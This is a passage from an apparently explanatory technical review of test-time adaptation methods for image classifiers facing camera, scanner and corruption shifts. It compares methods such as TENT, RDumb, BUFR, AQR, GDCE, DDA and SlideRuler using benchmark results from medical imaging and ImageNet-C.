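TENT ended up scoring far below the unadapted network, while updating only the normalisation statistics kept scores above it at every level. These statistics are recomputed for each batch, so an error in one batch does not carry over to the next. To guard against collapse, CoTTA resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step, while EATA skips uncertain or repetitive images and penalises weights for moving far from their starting values. EATA performed well here, but with a vision transformer on the medium level it scored 38.5%, below the unadapted model's 42.0%.

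RDumb restores the original network every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images, and then lets it adapt again. Resetting does little harm because adaptation is fast. On each corruption used for tuning, the underlying method's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images and then slowly declined. This decline occurred under a single, constant corruption, so it also matters to a hospital that replaces a scanner and keeps the new one for years. Such a hospital has little reason to keep training indefinitely. It could adapt the network once on a fixed set of images, check the result on some labelled ones, and then freeze the network.

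### Do newer defences prevent collapse?

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compares many later methods on CCC using shared code. On the hard level, 7 of the 13 existing methods and combinations in its main ResNet-50 comparison performed worse than the unadapted network. The table shows some of the results.

| Average accuracy on CCC | Easy | Medium | Hard |
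|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| PALM (2025) | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| EATA (2022) | 49.5% | 39.2% | 0.8% |
| EATA with COME (2025) | 46.7% | 36.6% | 0.8% |
| ROID (2024) | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with RDumb's fixed resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with ReservoirTTA (2025) | 50.9% | 40.9% | 13.7% |
| ROID with adaptive resets (2026) | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

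ROID keeps blending the adapted weights with the original ones, which seems to be among the more dependable defences. Lim and colleagues' own method, adaptive resets, tracks how strongly the network's average prediction concentrates on a few classes, and resets when the concentration exceeds its recent average. It restores the layers nearest the output first, and earlier layers too when the problem looks more severe, so that the network keeps some of what it has learned about the new images.

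Publication date is a poor guide to reliability here. PALM collapsed at every level. With a vision transformer, the ranked entropy method from 2025 did better than adaptive resets on the easy and medium levels, but on the hard level it averaged 11.0%, against 14.8% without adaptation. Results for the same method can also differ greatly between studies. EATA scored 8.7% on the hard level in Press and colleagues' test and 0.8% in this one. Operators therefore have to test the exact implementation they will run, over a realistic length of time.

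Adaptive resets have performed best so far, but Lim and colleagues tuned them on a small part of the hard level, and 22% accuracy would be useless in most applications. In their batch-size test, accuracy also fell for all three methods as batches shrank from 128 images to 16. These long tests all use digital corruptions, so they show that collapse can happen, but not how soon it would happen with a real camera.

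### Blood cells from four sources

*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) tests several of these ideas on images of white blood cells, using real changes of equipment. It uses 15 feature extractors, or encoders, with fixed weights. Some were trained on blood cells, some on tissue slides and some on general photographs. For each encoder, Sharma and Tapadiva trained a simple classifier head to sort cells into five types, using 70% of 10,298 images from one source dataset. They then applied it to three other datasets, Matek, MLL23 and Raabin, which were recorded with different equipment, including a smartphone attached to a microscope for one of them.

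The main measure is macro-F1. For each cell type, F1 combines the share of cells of that type that the classifier identifies correctly with the share of its predictions of that type that are correct. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores across types, so rare types count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1. The table shows five of the encoders.

| Encoder | Learned from | Source | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
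|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedDino | blood cells | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DINOv2-B | general pictures | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| DinoBloom-L | blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| Phikon | tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |
| CLIP-B/16 | pictures with captions | 0.981 | 0.387 | 0.386 | 0.337 |

All 15 encoders scored between 0.980 and 0.997 on new images from the source, and averaged about 0.47 across the three targets. DinoBloom-L was the best on the source and on Matek but only tenth on MLL23. The rank correlation between source and target results (1 if the order stays the same, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated) was 0.62 for Matek, 0.43 for Raabin and 0.27 for MLL23. When the researchers repeated the test with each dataset as the source, the best encoder on the source was not the best on the target in 8 of the 12 pairings.

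The low input resolution somewhat disadvantaged DinoBloom, but DinoBloom-L still scored below the smaller version on a subset of MLL23 at its preferred resolution. DinoBloom had already been trained on all three target datasets, though without the study's classifier head, which makes its poor result on MLL23 more surprising. The datasets differ in laboratory, staining and patients as well as scanner, so the scanner may not account for the whole loss.

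Calibration was also much worse on the targets, where the ECE averaged 0.35, compared with 0.004 on the source. Fitting a temperature on source images lowered the target ECE only to 0.32, because the classifiers were well calibrated on the source and the fitted temperature was close to 1.

The most noticeable change in the features was a shift in their averages, which new statistics should correct. Whether they did depended on the mix of cells. Sharma and Tapadiva drew batches of 400 cells in six mixes from each of three target datasets, giving 18 combinations. One mix had equal shares of the five cell types, one resembled normal blood, with 62% neutrophils and 1% basophils, and one contained 80% neutrophils.

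| Method | Average change in macro-F1 | Combinations made worse |
|---|---|---|
| New statistics for all features | +0.032 | 6 of 18 |
| Information maximisation, as in SHOT | −0.029 | 10 of 18 |
| Correction for label shift | −0.035 | 18 of 18 |
| Class-balanced re-standardisation | +0.059 | 0 of 18 |
| The same, with the true labels | +0.098 | 0 of 18 |

Recomputing the normalisation statistics in the ordinary way helped when the cell types were balanced, but it lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 on the mix that resembled normal blood and by 0.08 on the mix with 80% neutrophils. Testing only on balanced batches would have missed these losses.

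### Balancing the classes before computing the statistics

Class-balanced re-standardisation prevents the most common class from dominating the averages. It needs no labels and no training:

1. Run the original classifier on a batch of target cells and record the class it predicts for each.
2. Average the features of the cells within each predicted class.
3. Take the plain average of these class averages, so that each class counts equally however many cells it has. This is the new mean, $\bar{\mu}$.
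4. Compute the spread of the features around their own class averages, pooled over the classes. This is the new standard deviation, $\bar{\sigma}$.
5. Replace each cell's features $z$ with $(z - \bar{\mu})/\bar{\sigma}$ and run the classifier head again.

In the camera example, suppose 80% of the items are B and a new camera adds 15, so class A reads 115 and class B reads 165. The ordinary mean is 155, which is 30 above the old mean of 125 and twice the camera's actual effect. The original classifier still sorts these items correctly, so the balanced mean is $(115 + 165)/2 = 140$, which is 15 above the old one. In the study, the balanced mean alone produced 0.053 of the 0.059 gain.

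The correction depends on the first round of predictions. If the classifier predicts the same type for every cell, the balanced mean equals the ordinary mean, and the method uses the source standard deviation. Wrong predictions also explain why the method achieved only about 61% of the gain possible with true labels. The gain of 0.059 is small compared with the loss of roughly 0.5 that the change of dataset caused. The 18 positive results are averages over encoders, and for individual encoders the method lowered macro-F1 in 29 of 270 cases.

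Small batches are also a problem because they may contain no cells of a rare type. If basophils make up 1% of cells, a batch of 32 includes one only about a quarter of the time. Sharma and Tapadiva recommend using at least 32 cells, or pooling statistics over several batches when the mix of cell types is very uneven. With the mix that resembled normal blood, the correction made the result worse in 47% of batches of 16, 34% of batches of 32 and 33% of batches of 128. The recommended minimum therefore makes the average gain more dependable, but the correction can still make the result worse on a particular batch.

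The method reduced the ECE from 0.35 to 0.29, or to 0.25 when combined with the source temperature. Fitting the temperature on only 32 labelled cells from the new equipment reduced the ECE much more, to about 0.09.

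## Restoring the original features

New normalisation statistics correct only the mean and variance of each filter. Feature Restoration (FR) trains the feature extractor on unlabelled target images until each feature has the same distribution as it had on the source equipment. Eastwood and colleagues designed it for measurement shifts in their functional sense. Its bottom-up form, BUFR, trains the early layers before the later ones. After deployment, both forms use a small summary of the original images, stored beforehand, instead of the images themselves.

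### What the method stores and how it trains

The summary consists of histograms, one for each feature and one for each class score. The method works as follows:

1. Before deployment, run the source images through the trained network and note the smallest and largest value of each feature and class score.
2. Divide each range into bins and store the share of images in each bin. Eastwood and colleagues use eight bins, six inside the range and two for values beyond its ends.
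3. After the equipment change, run a batch of unlabelled target images through the network and compute the same histograms.
4. Measure how far they are from the stored ones, and change the weights of the feature extractor slightly to bring them closer. The classifier head stays as it was.
5. Repeat with further batches.

The histograms for a network trained on ImageNet take up about 0.5 MB, compared with 173 MB for the network and 138 GB for the images, so a manufacturer could easily include them with the model. An operator whose classifier came without the histograms cannot use the method.

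The loss in step 4 adds up the differences over all $D$ features and all $C$ class scores:

$$L = \sum_{d=1}^{D} D_{\text{SKL}}(p_d, q_d) + \sum_{k=1}^{C} D_{\text{SKL}}(p'_k, q'_k)$$

Here $p_d$ and $q_d$ are the source and target histograms of feature $d$, and $p'_k$ and $q'_k$ are those of the score for class $k$. $D_{\text{SKL}}$ is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical:

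$$D_{\text{SKL}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_b p_b \ln\frac{p_b}{q_b} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_b q_b \ln\frac{q_b}{p_b} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_b (p_b - q_b)\ln\frac{p_b}{q_b}$$

For example, the values of a feature with three bins might usually fall in the middle bin on the source equipment and in the high bin on the new equipment.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source share $p_b$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
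| Target share $q_b$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Contribution to $D_{\text{SKL}}$ | 0.035 | 0.104 | 0.220 |

The total is about 0.36, and most of it comes from the overfull high bin. If training moves the target shares to 0.18, 0.50 and 0.32, the total falls to 0.04. This loss does not reward confident predictions.

Ordinary histograms would not work for training because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves every image in the same bin, so the loss stays the same and its gradient is zero. FR therefore uses soft bins, which split a value between two bins when it lies near their boundary. With the setting Eastwood and colleagues use, a value that is above a boundary by 1% of the feature's range counts 73% towards the upper bin and 27% towards the lower one.

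Histograms also capture details of a feature's distribution that its mean and variance don't. In the network trained on CIFAR-10, the distributions of many features had two peaks, roughly "pattern present" and "pattern absent". Under impulse noise, they had a single peak but a similar mean. On EMNIST-DA, matching only the mean and variance of each feature gave 51.8% accuracy, and matching the histograms gave 74.4%.

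### Accuracy and calibration after adaptation

The table compares FR and BUFR with the methods from the previous section. Each cell gives accuracy, then expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points. Accuracy without adaptation was 29.5%, 57.8%, 36.4% and 55.8% on the four test sets. Only EMNIST-DA has results for the complete SHOT method, and the other SHOT figures are for its information maximisation loss alone.

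| Method | EMNIST-DA | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | CAMELYON17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBN | 46.2%, 30.3 | 80.4%, 11.2 | 56.6%, 12.5 | 84.0%, 13.5 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 50.0%, 49.9 | 82.5%, 17.5 | 62.1%, 37.7 | 90.6%, 8.8 |
| TENT | – | 86.6%, 12.8 | 66.0%, 25.7 | – |
| SHOT | 80.0%, 19.7 | 85.4%, 14.6 | 67.0%, 32.9 | 89.9%, 9.7 |
| FR | 74.4%, 12.9 | 87.2%, 11.3 | 65.5%, 15.7 | 89.5%, 9.8 |
| BUFR | 86.1%, 4.7 | 89.4%, 10.0 | 68.5%, 14.5 | 89.7%, 9.6 |

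BUFR's average on EMNIST-DA is close to the 86.8% that the network reached after training on labelled target images. But much of its lead over SHOT comes from the five recolouring shifts, which are unlike a change of camera. On the other eight shifts, BUFR scored 87.3% and SHOT 85.6%. BUFR was still much better calibrated on those eight, with an ECE of 4.0 compared with 14.6 for SHOT.

If a network is overconfident throughout, adding its accuracy and ECE gives a rough estimate of its average confidence. On CIFAR-100-C, this estimate is 99.8% for pseudo-labelling, 92% for TENT and 83% for BUFR, compared with 81% for the original network on clean images. BUFR's estimate should be close to the original network's, because matching the class scores to the stored histograms also brings confidence back to near its original level.

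That is only appropriate if the original accuracy is restored too. On the tissue slides, BUFR's accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 99.3% at the source hospital, but its average confidence by the same estimate was still about 99%. A pathologist would therefore see scores that looked as certain as before, despite the higher error rate. BUFR avoids the extra overconfidence that entropy minimisation causes, but its confidence scores still need checking against some labelled target images.

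CAMELYON17 is also the only one of the four test sets with real changes of equipment. Which method does best on it depends on the number of unlabelled images:

| Images per class | AdaBN | Pseudo-labelling | SHOT | BUFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| 50 | 83.7% | 83.6% | 83.7% | 87.0% |
| 500 | 83.9% | 85.0% | 86.4% | 89.1% |
| over 15,000 | 84.0% | 90.6% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

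Pseudo-labelling suits this task because there are only two classes and the model gets 84% of predictions right with new statistics alone. Its lead when using all the images is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. BUFR's advantage with 50 images per class is more useful to a hospital that has just replaced its scanner. However, these small samples contained equal numbers of tumour and healthy patches, and a hospital could not arrange that without labels.

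### Why the early layers come first

FR and BUFR use the same loss, so their gap of almost 12 points on EMNIST-DA comes from the order of training. In the earlier edge-filter example, where a new camera halves the contrast, doubling the filter's weights restores the inputs to all later layers, so none of them needs to change. Training all layers at once changes the later ones anyway, and may damage what they learned from labelled images.

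BUFR therefore trains only the first block of layers for the first 30 passes through the target images. It then adds the remaining blocks one at a time, using smaller update steps as it adds more. On several EMNIST-DA shifts, training the first two blocks was enough. On the "crystals" shift, updating the first layer alone brought the responses in all later layers close to their old distributions.

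EMNIST-DA contains the clean original of every altered character, so Eastwood and colleagues could also check whether adaptation restored each image's original features. The average distance from those features was 3.2 without adaptation, 3.1 with AdaBN, 1.8 with FR and 1.2 with BUFR. The order of training mattered most on the "sky" shift, where FR reached 15.3% accuracy and BUFR 84.6%. It made almost no difference on the tissue slides.

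Experiments with labelled data support the idea more directly. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained one part of a network at a time on a small labelled target set and kept the rest fixed. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, training only the first block beat training the whole network by almost 3 points. The table gives their results for a CLIP model on two real shifts: tissue slides from a new hospital, and satellite pictures from other regions and years.

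| Layers trained | CAMELYON17 | Satellite pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| All | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| The first layer only | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| The first three | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| The last three | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| The last layer only | 90.1% | 36.9% |

On the tissue slides, where staining and scanning differ, training the first layer worked best. On the satellite pictures, where the buildings themselves differ in shape and spacing, training later layers worked better. When the researchers swapped the class labels, training the last layer worked best. This fits the view that training the early layers is the best way to handle a change in how images are recorded, while a change in meaning is best handled by training the last layers. The advantage of training only the first block shrank as the number of labelled images grew.

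Lee and colleagues also tested a method that trains on one unlabelled image at a time, making the network's average prediction over altered copies of that image more certain. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was 46.5% without adaptation, 49.0% when the method changed only the first block, and 1.8% when it changed all layers. When the researchers restored the original weights after every image, accuracy was 46.7% with only the first block changed and 47.8% with all layers changed. In this test, changing only the first block helped mainly by preventing errors from building up from one image to the next.

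The rule does not hold for every kind of shift. Sahoo, ElAraby and colleagues (2024), in *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation*, adapted one of a network's four blocks at a time, mostly to shifts such as the change from photographs to drawings. The best block depended on the shift, and could also depend on the loss function when the shift was the same. In cases chosen because the block made a large difference, accuracy averaged 64.1% when adapting the best block, 53.6% when adapting all four and 43.5% when adapting the worst.

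Finding the best block requires labels, so Sahoo and colleagues propose a method that selects a layer without them. For each new image, it computes the update that the loss would make to each layer, then changes only the layer whose update best agrees with that layer's overall movement so far. The method reached 59.4% on the same cases. On a sequence of CIFAR-10-C corruptions, applying the SHOT loss to all layers raised the error rate from 43.5% to 89.3%, while the selective version lowered it to 20.5%. An operator who knows that only the camera has changed has good reason to start with the early layers, but one who doesn't know the cause might do better with a method that selects the layer automatically.

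### Where matching histograms goes wrong

Two sets of features can have identical histograms and still differ. Suppose two features are both 0 for class A and both 1 for class B, and the head adds them up, so that a total of 0 means A and 2 means B. After a camera change, the first and second features are 0 and 1 for class A, and 1 and 0 for class B. If the classes are equally common, each feature is still 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so both histograms are unchanged, but the total is now 1 for every image.

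The histograms of the class scores do reveal this problem, because the peaks at 0 and 2 have merged into one at 1. Including the class scores in the loss raised FR's accuracy by 3.2 points on CIFAR-100-C and by 0.5 on CIFAR-10-C. But some errors don't change these histograms either. Eastwood and colleagues give the example of a cloud of points spread equally in every direction, where the correct class depends only on the horizontal position. Rotating the cloud by 90 degrees leaves all the histograms unchanged, but a classifier that has to tell left from right then uses the original vertical position and is correct only half the time.

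A histogram of all features together would hold more information, but it would be too large to store. The network for EMNIST-DA has 128 features, and eight bins for each would make $8^{128}$ combinations. Storing the features' means and covariances takes far less space and still records how they vary together. This gave 67.9% accuracy on EMNIST-DA, compared with 51.8% for means and variances alone and 74.4% for FR. On "sky", the covariances did better than FR, so the two kinds of information can complement each other.

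A change in the class mix causes a more practical problem. Suppose the camera stays the same and the original classifier makes no mistakes, but class B goes from half of all items to 80%. To match the old class scores, the adapted network has to label half of the items A. Only 20% are A, so at least 30% of all items get the wrong label.

Eastwood and colleagues measured this effect on VisDA-C, a benchmark of generated and real pictures that they otherwise exclude. Cars make up 8% of its source pictures and 19% of its target pictures. BUFR reached 72.9% on the standard version and 83.1% when all classes were equally common in both sets. SHOT improved less, from 82.9% to 85.0%. VisDA-C is not a measurement shift, so the exact figures may not carry over, but BUFR would lose accuracy for the same reason in a hospital that replaces its scanner and starts to see sicker patients.

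If the new class mix is known, an operator who has stored a separate histogram for each class could reweight them before matching. *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also describes the features class by class, but uses neither source data nor gradient training. Such methods depend on assigning unlabelled images to the right classes, which is hardest when the shift is severe.

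Several features of the experiments also make the results look better than an operator should expect:

- **Labelled tuning:** Eastwood and colleagues chose the learning rate, from five values between 0.0001 and 1, on labelled target images. They did the same for the rival methods, so the comparison is fair, but an operator without labels has to guess.
- **Small networks:** The main results come from a five-layer network and ResNet-18. On the standard VisDA-C task, with a larger ResNet-101 that had first learned from ImageNet, BUFR did slightly worse than plain FR. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the earlier training had already made the first layers robust.
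- **Shifts that suit the method:** On MNIST-C digits that had moved within the picture, BUFR scored 64.5%, the same as no adaptation, while SHOT reached 78.7%.

BUFR is also hard to use while images are still arriving, because users must decide in advance how long to train each block. FR can learn from a single pass. When it did, it averaged 85.9% on CIFAR-10-C, ahead of TENT's 81.8%, but TENT was slightly ahead on CIFAR-100-C. BUFR's limitation matters little to a hospital that adapts its network only once after replacing a scanner.

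### Later tests and extensions

Adachi, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Test-time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment*, tested FR on networks that predict a number instead of a class. Their own method is SSA. They report $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for predictions worse than that.

| Prediction | What changes | No adaptation | New statistics | FR | SSA |
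|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from a face | 13 severe corruptions | −0.678 | 0.654 | 0.700 | 0.731 |
| Angle of the head | men to women, or the reverse | 0.706 | 0.746 | −0.357 | 0.778 |
| Value of a digit | house numbers to handwriting | 0.406 | 0.396 | 0.369 | 0.511 |
| House price (no images) | inland to coastal areas | 0.605 | 0.318 | 0.510 | 0.639 |

Feature restoration (FR) improved on the unadapted network only in the test where the photographed subjects stayed the same. This fits the argument that restoring the original features is appropriate for measurement shifts but can be harmful for other changes.

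However, SSA also matches distributions, and it helped in all four tests. Adachi and colleagues blame FR's failures on features that carry little information. In the networks that predict head angles, an average of only 713 of the 2,048 features varied at all, and those varied in about 35 independent directions. FR gives every feature the same weight. SSA matches means and variances only along the directions in which the source features varied most, and gives more weight to directions that affect the prediction. Classifiers tend to have more varied features, so FR may not fail as badly with them, but checking for unused features before matching would be sensible.

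Matching feature distributions is still a standard aim. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a response to corruptions and sensor changes, among other shifts. Newer methods differ in what they match and whether they train the network.

*Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, AQR, that needs no training. AQR stores 101 percentiles of every filter's responses to 10,000 source images. For each target batch, it replaces every response with the source value of the same rank, as UPA does with a classifier's final scores. If the new equipment changes each filter's responses by an increasing function, AQR undoes the change exactly, given enough images. Updating the means and variances can do this only if the function is a straight line.

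The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 3, with batches of 128 images.

| Network | No adaptation | New statistics | AQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with batch normalisation | 41.6% | 52.7% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation | 55.7% | – | 56.6% |
| Vision transformer, trained on ImageNet only | 49.7% | – | 52.8% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained on a larger set | 60.0% | – | 63.7% |

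AQR improves only slightly on new statistics where both methods apply. It is more useful for vision transformers, which have no stored statistics to replace. It also lowered the first network's accuracy on two kinds of blur, possibly because blur mixes neighbouring pixels instead of changing each response by a fixed function. Mehrbod and colleagues reset TENT after every batch, which gave it little chance to improve, and they did not include BUFR. Their results therefore show that restoring distributions can extend to newer networks, but not which method is best. AQR also computes its percentiles from each batch, so an uneven class mix can skew its corrections, as it can with FR.

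To avoid retraining a large model's feature extractor, one can instead adjust the source features to match the new data. *Input- and Feature-Space Correction for Cross-Hospital IHC Grading* (2026) describes ways to shift the labelled source features until their means, spreads or covariances match those from the new hospital, and then train a new classifier head on them. This requires keeping the labelled source features, which take up more space than histograms and may raise privacy concerns.

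Another approach uses reference pictures of roughly the same scene. *FREST*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, adapts a network that outlines objects in street scenes so that it works in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Each bad-weather picture is paired with an unlabelled one taken from nearly the same place in clear weather. The pictures never match exactly, because cars and people move, so the method first learns to separate the effects of the weather from the content of the scene. It then trains the network to remove those effects from the bad-weather features. A pathology laboratory has an easier task while it still has the old scanner, since it can scan the same slide on both the old and new machines and compare the features of each spot of tissue directly. This avoids the problems of matching features separately and of a changed class mix.

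## Correcting the image or controlling the camera

An operator can also keep the classifier fixed and correct the image or the extracted features, or adjust the camera's settings. This avoids the kind of collapse seen with TENT in long tests, but a correction can still remove details that determine the label or add false ones.

### A tone curve for X-rays

X-ray machines from different manufacturers can turn the same amount of radiation into different shades of grey. CT scanners use a calibrated scale, but X-ray images have no universal standard. New normalisation statistics cannot correct differences that follow a curve instead of a straight line. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction*, therefore trained a small network called GDCE to correct such curves. For each image, GDCE outputs a series of coefficients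 $\alpha_n$ between −1 and 1, which a fixed formula applies one after another to every pixel value $I$ (0 for black, 1 for white):

$$I_n = I_{n-1} + \alpha_n I_{n-1}(1-I_{n-1})$$

With two coefficients of 0.5, a dark pixel goes from 0.20 to 0.28 and then to 0.38, and a medium one from 0.50 to 0.63 and then to 0.74. Black and white pixels do not change. Pixels with the same value get the same new value, so the curve cannot add a spot to a uniform area, but it also cannot remove noise or blur.

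To train GDCE, Lu and colleagues froze a classifier that had learned from one machine's images. They passed labelled images from another machine through GDCE and adjusted GDCE to make the frozen classifier give the right labels. A second loss kept the corrected images similar in general appearance to those from the first machine. The method needs labels but not pairs of images showing the same patient. For breast density, which is graded from A to D, the researchers used 800 labelled training images from each new machine.

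On images from a Senograph machine, limiting the images to the brightness range used for display raised the density classifier's AUC from 0.52 to 0.80, and adding GDCE raised it to 0.89. An ordinary preprocessing step therefore accounted for about three quarters of the gain. On images from a Clearview machine, the AUC was 0.90 with and without GDCE. Results improved for grades B and C but got worse for A and D. There were too few training examples of A and D from the new machines, and GDCE brightened the dark images and darkened the bright ones too much.

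In a second task, detecting pneumonia, the correction raised the share of alarms that were correct from 55% to 71% but lowered the share of pneumonia cases detected from 97% to 73%. Half of the test images showed pneumonia, so these figures correspond to a rise in accuracy from about 59% to 72%, close to the 75% on the original machine. Before the correction, the classifier raised an alarm for almost nine in ten patients, so a new decision threshold might have achieved part of the improvement without changing the images.

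Even a shallow GDCE with seven convolution layers overfitted. As its capacity grew, accuracy rose on the validation images, which contained only grades B and C, and fell on the test images, which contained all four grades. Validation accuracy exceeded the classifier's accuracy on its original machine, which correcting brightness alone should not achieve. The likely reason is that GDCE chooses a new curve for every image, so it can learn to recognise a grade and pick the curve that pushes the classifier towards it. Lu and colleagues question whether equipment changes call for much deeper networks that alter individual pixels. Because the validation images lacked two grades, it is hard to tell how much of the overfitting came from the network's size.

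### Redrawing the image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, train one on source images and use it to redraw target images. Their method, diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA), works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the target image, enough to hide the effects of the shift but not the object.
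2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise step by step. It has learned only from source images, so the result tends to look like one.
3. After each step, compare coarse, low-resolution versions of the new picture and the target image, and move the new picture towards the target image.
4. Classify both the target image and the redrawn one, and average the probabilities.

Averaging the two predictions limits the damage from a bad redrawing. If the classifier gives "dog" 80% on the target image and 30% on the redrawn one, the average is 55%, so "dog" can still be the predicted class.

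DDA handles every image separately, so the class mix and the order of the images do not affect it. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.7% to 29.7%. When Gao and colleagues mixed all 15 corruptions together, DDA still reached 29.7%, but new normalisation statistics gave only 10.3%, because one set of statistics cannot suit 15 kinds of image. They also tried BUFR on this mix but could not tune it to beat the unadapted network. DDA took 13.5 seconds per image on a 2018 graphics card. A faster version took 2.4 seconds and reached 27.0%.

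The benefit depends heavily on the type of corruption. Yu, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringTTA*, tested DDA with ResNet-50 on 500 pictures at the highest severity:

| Corruption | No correction | DDA |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.2% | 50.4% |
| Pixelation | 30.4% | 47.8% |
| Defocus blur | 12.0% | 12.4% |
| Brightness | 54.8% | 55.0% |
| Contrast | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Fog | 21.4% | 18.6% |

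DDA preserves the coarse structure of the target image so that the object stays recognisable. Low contrast and fog are part of that structure, so DDA preserves them too. It therefore works much better for a noisier sensor than for a new tone curve, which a correction like GDCE handles more directly.

A diffusion model can also add false detail. Yu and colleagues give the example of a salamander picture with digital frost added. ResNet-50 misclassified it as a garden spider, but "salamander" was among its five most probable classes. After DDA strengthened the frost pattern, the network classified the picture as a spider web, and "salamander" dropped out of the top 25. Their method redraws several versions of each picture and favours those that fit the classifier's original candidate classes. It raised average accuracy only from 31.1% to 31.6%. Using the true labels to choose between versions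 gave 33.5%, so better selection alone could not have helped much.

Invented or missing detail is more dangerous in a medical scan, where a small spot may decide the diagnosis. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025), a survey of ways to make scans from different hospitals comparable, warns of this risk with generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator. Medical datasets are small and their images look alike, so these networks may produce typical anatomy and lose details specific to the patient.

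Redrawn images can also differ from real source images in ways that affect the classifier. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes a method, SDA, that addresses this by fine-tuning the classifier on diffusion-made images before deployment. That may help, but it loses the advantage of leaving the classifier unchanged. The accuracy figures for DDA all come from tests on digital corruptions, so they do not show how well it would correct for a new camera.

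### Estimating a scanner's effect from the rest of the slide

*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) describes a way to correct a large pathology model's features without altering the image or the model. The method, SlideRuler, estimates how a scanner has shifted the features of one region of tissue by examining other regions of the same slide. It needs only one scan of the slide in use, but training it requires slides scanned on several machines.

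For training, Hou and Huang used the repeated scans in SCORPION, which cover ten matched regions on each of 48 slides. They compared the features of each region across the five machines and found up to 16 directions in which the scanner changed the features most. These directions form the columns of a matrix $U$. To correct a region with features $z$, the method does the following:

1. Take the slide's nine other regions as controls. For each control, find the eight most similar regions in a stored collection from the source scanner, ignoring the directions in $U$.
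2. Measure how far each control lies from the average of its eight matches along the directions in $U$. Take the median over the nine controls, $a$.
3. Predict the region's own shift from $a$ with a linear formula learned from the repeated scans, and subtract it:

$$z^* = z - U\,\hat{e}(a)$$

Suppose only one direction is sensitive to the scanner, and the controls lie a median of 3 units from their matches along it. If the shift of a region in training was typically 90% of the controls' median, the method subtracts 2.7 units. The method compares each control with similar tissue because an unusual mix of tissue would shift a plain average over the slide and look like a scanner effect.

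Hou and Huang tested two pathology models on slides left out of training. The table gives the average distance between a tissue region's features on the source scanner and its features on another scanner. The linear map predicts the source-scanner features directly from the region's features on the other scanner.

| Model | Scanner included in training | No correction | Linear map | SlideRuler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
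| Prost40M | yes | 18.7 | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| Prost40M | no | 18.7 | 13.3 | 13.9 |
| DistillPath | yes | 17.6 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| DistillPath | no | 17.6 | 15.4 | 14.7 |

SlideRuler reduced the distance by 16% to 39%. The simpler linear map did better on average for Prost40M, but it was less dependable. On scanners not used in training, it moved 19.6% of regions noticeably farther from their source features, compared with 3.1% for SlideRuler.

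To test whether the slide itself mattered, Hou and Huang replaced the nine controls with regions from a different slide scanned on the same machine, using 32 random assignments. The correct slide gave better results in all four settings, but using it accounted for only 6% to 9% of the total reduction in distance. Any slide from that scanner could have supplied most of the benefit, so a laboratory could get most of the improvement from a single correction per scanner.

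The researchers did not test whether diagnoses became more accurate. Earlier scanner comparisons found that AUCs stayed steady even when features shifted, so a smaller distance may not improve a classifier. The test also used the same stained slides throughout, so it does not cover a change of stain.

For prostate biopsies, Hou and Huang propose using only healthy glands and connective tissue as controls. Even with dense sampling, only 58 of 105 scans had enough of both, and too few patients qualified for a test of the full correction.

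### Letting the classifier choose the exposure

Lens, the method that Baek and colleagues introduced in 2025, acts before the final picture exists, so it can avoid overexposure instead of trying to correct it. The camera photographs the same scene with several combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. The classifier processes all the photos, and Lens keeps the one with the highest confidence:

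$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s}\ \max_k\ p_k(x_s)$$

where $x_s$ is the photo taken with setting $s$ and $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. This needs no labels or training. But if one photo of a dog gives "dog" with 83% confidence and a darker one gives "cat" with 91%, Lens picks the darker one and the answer is wrong.

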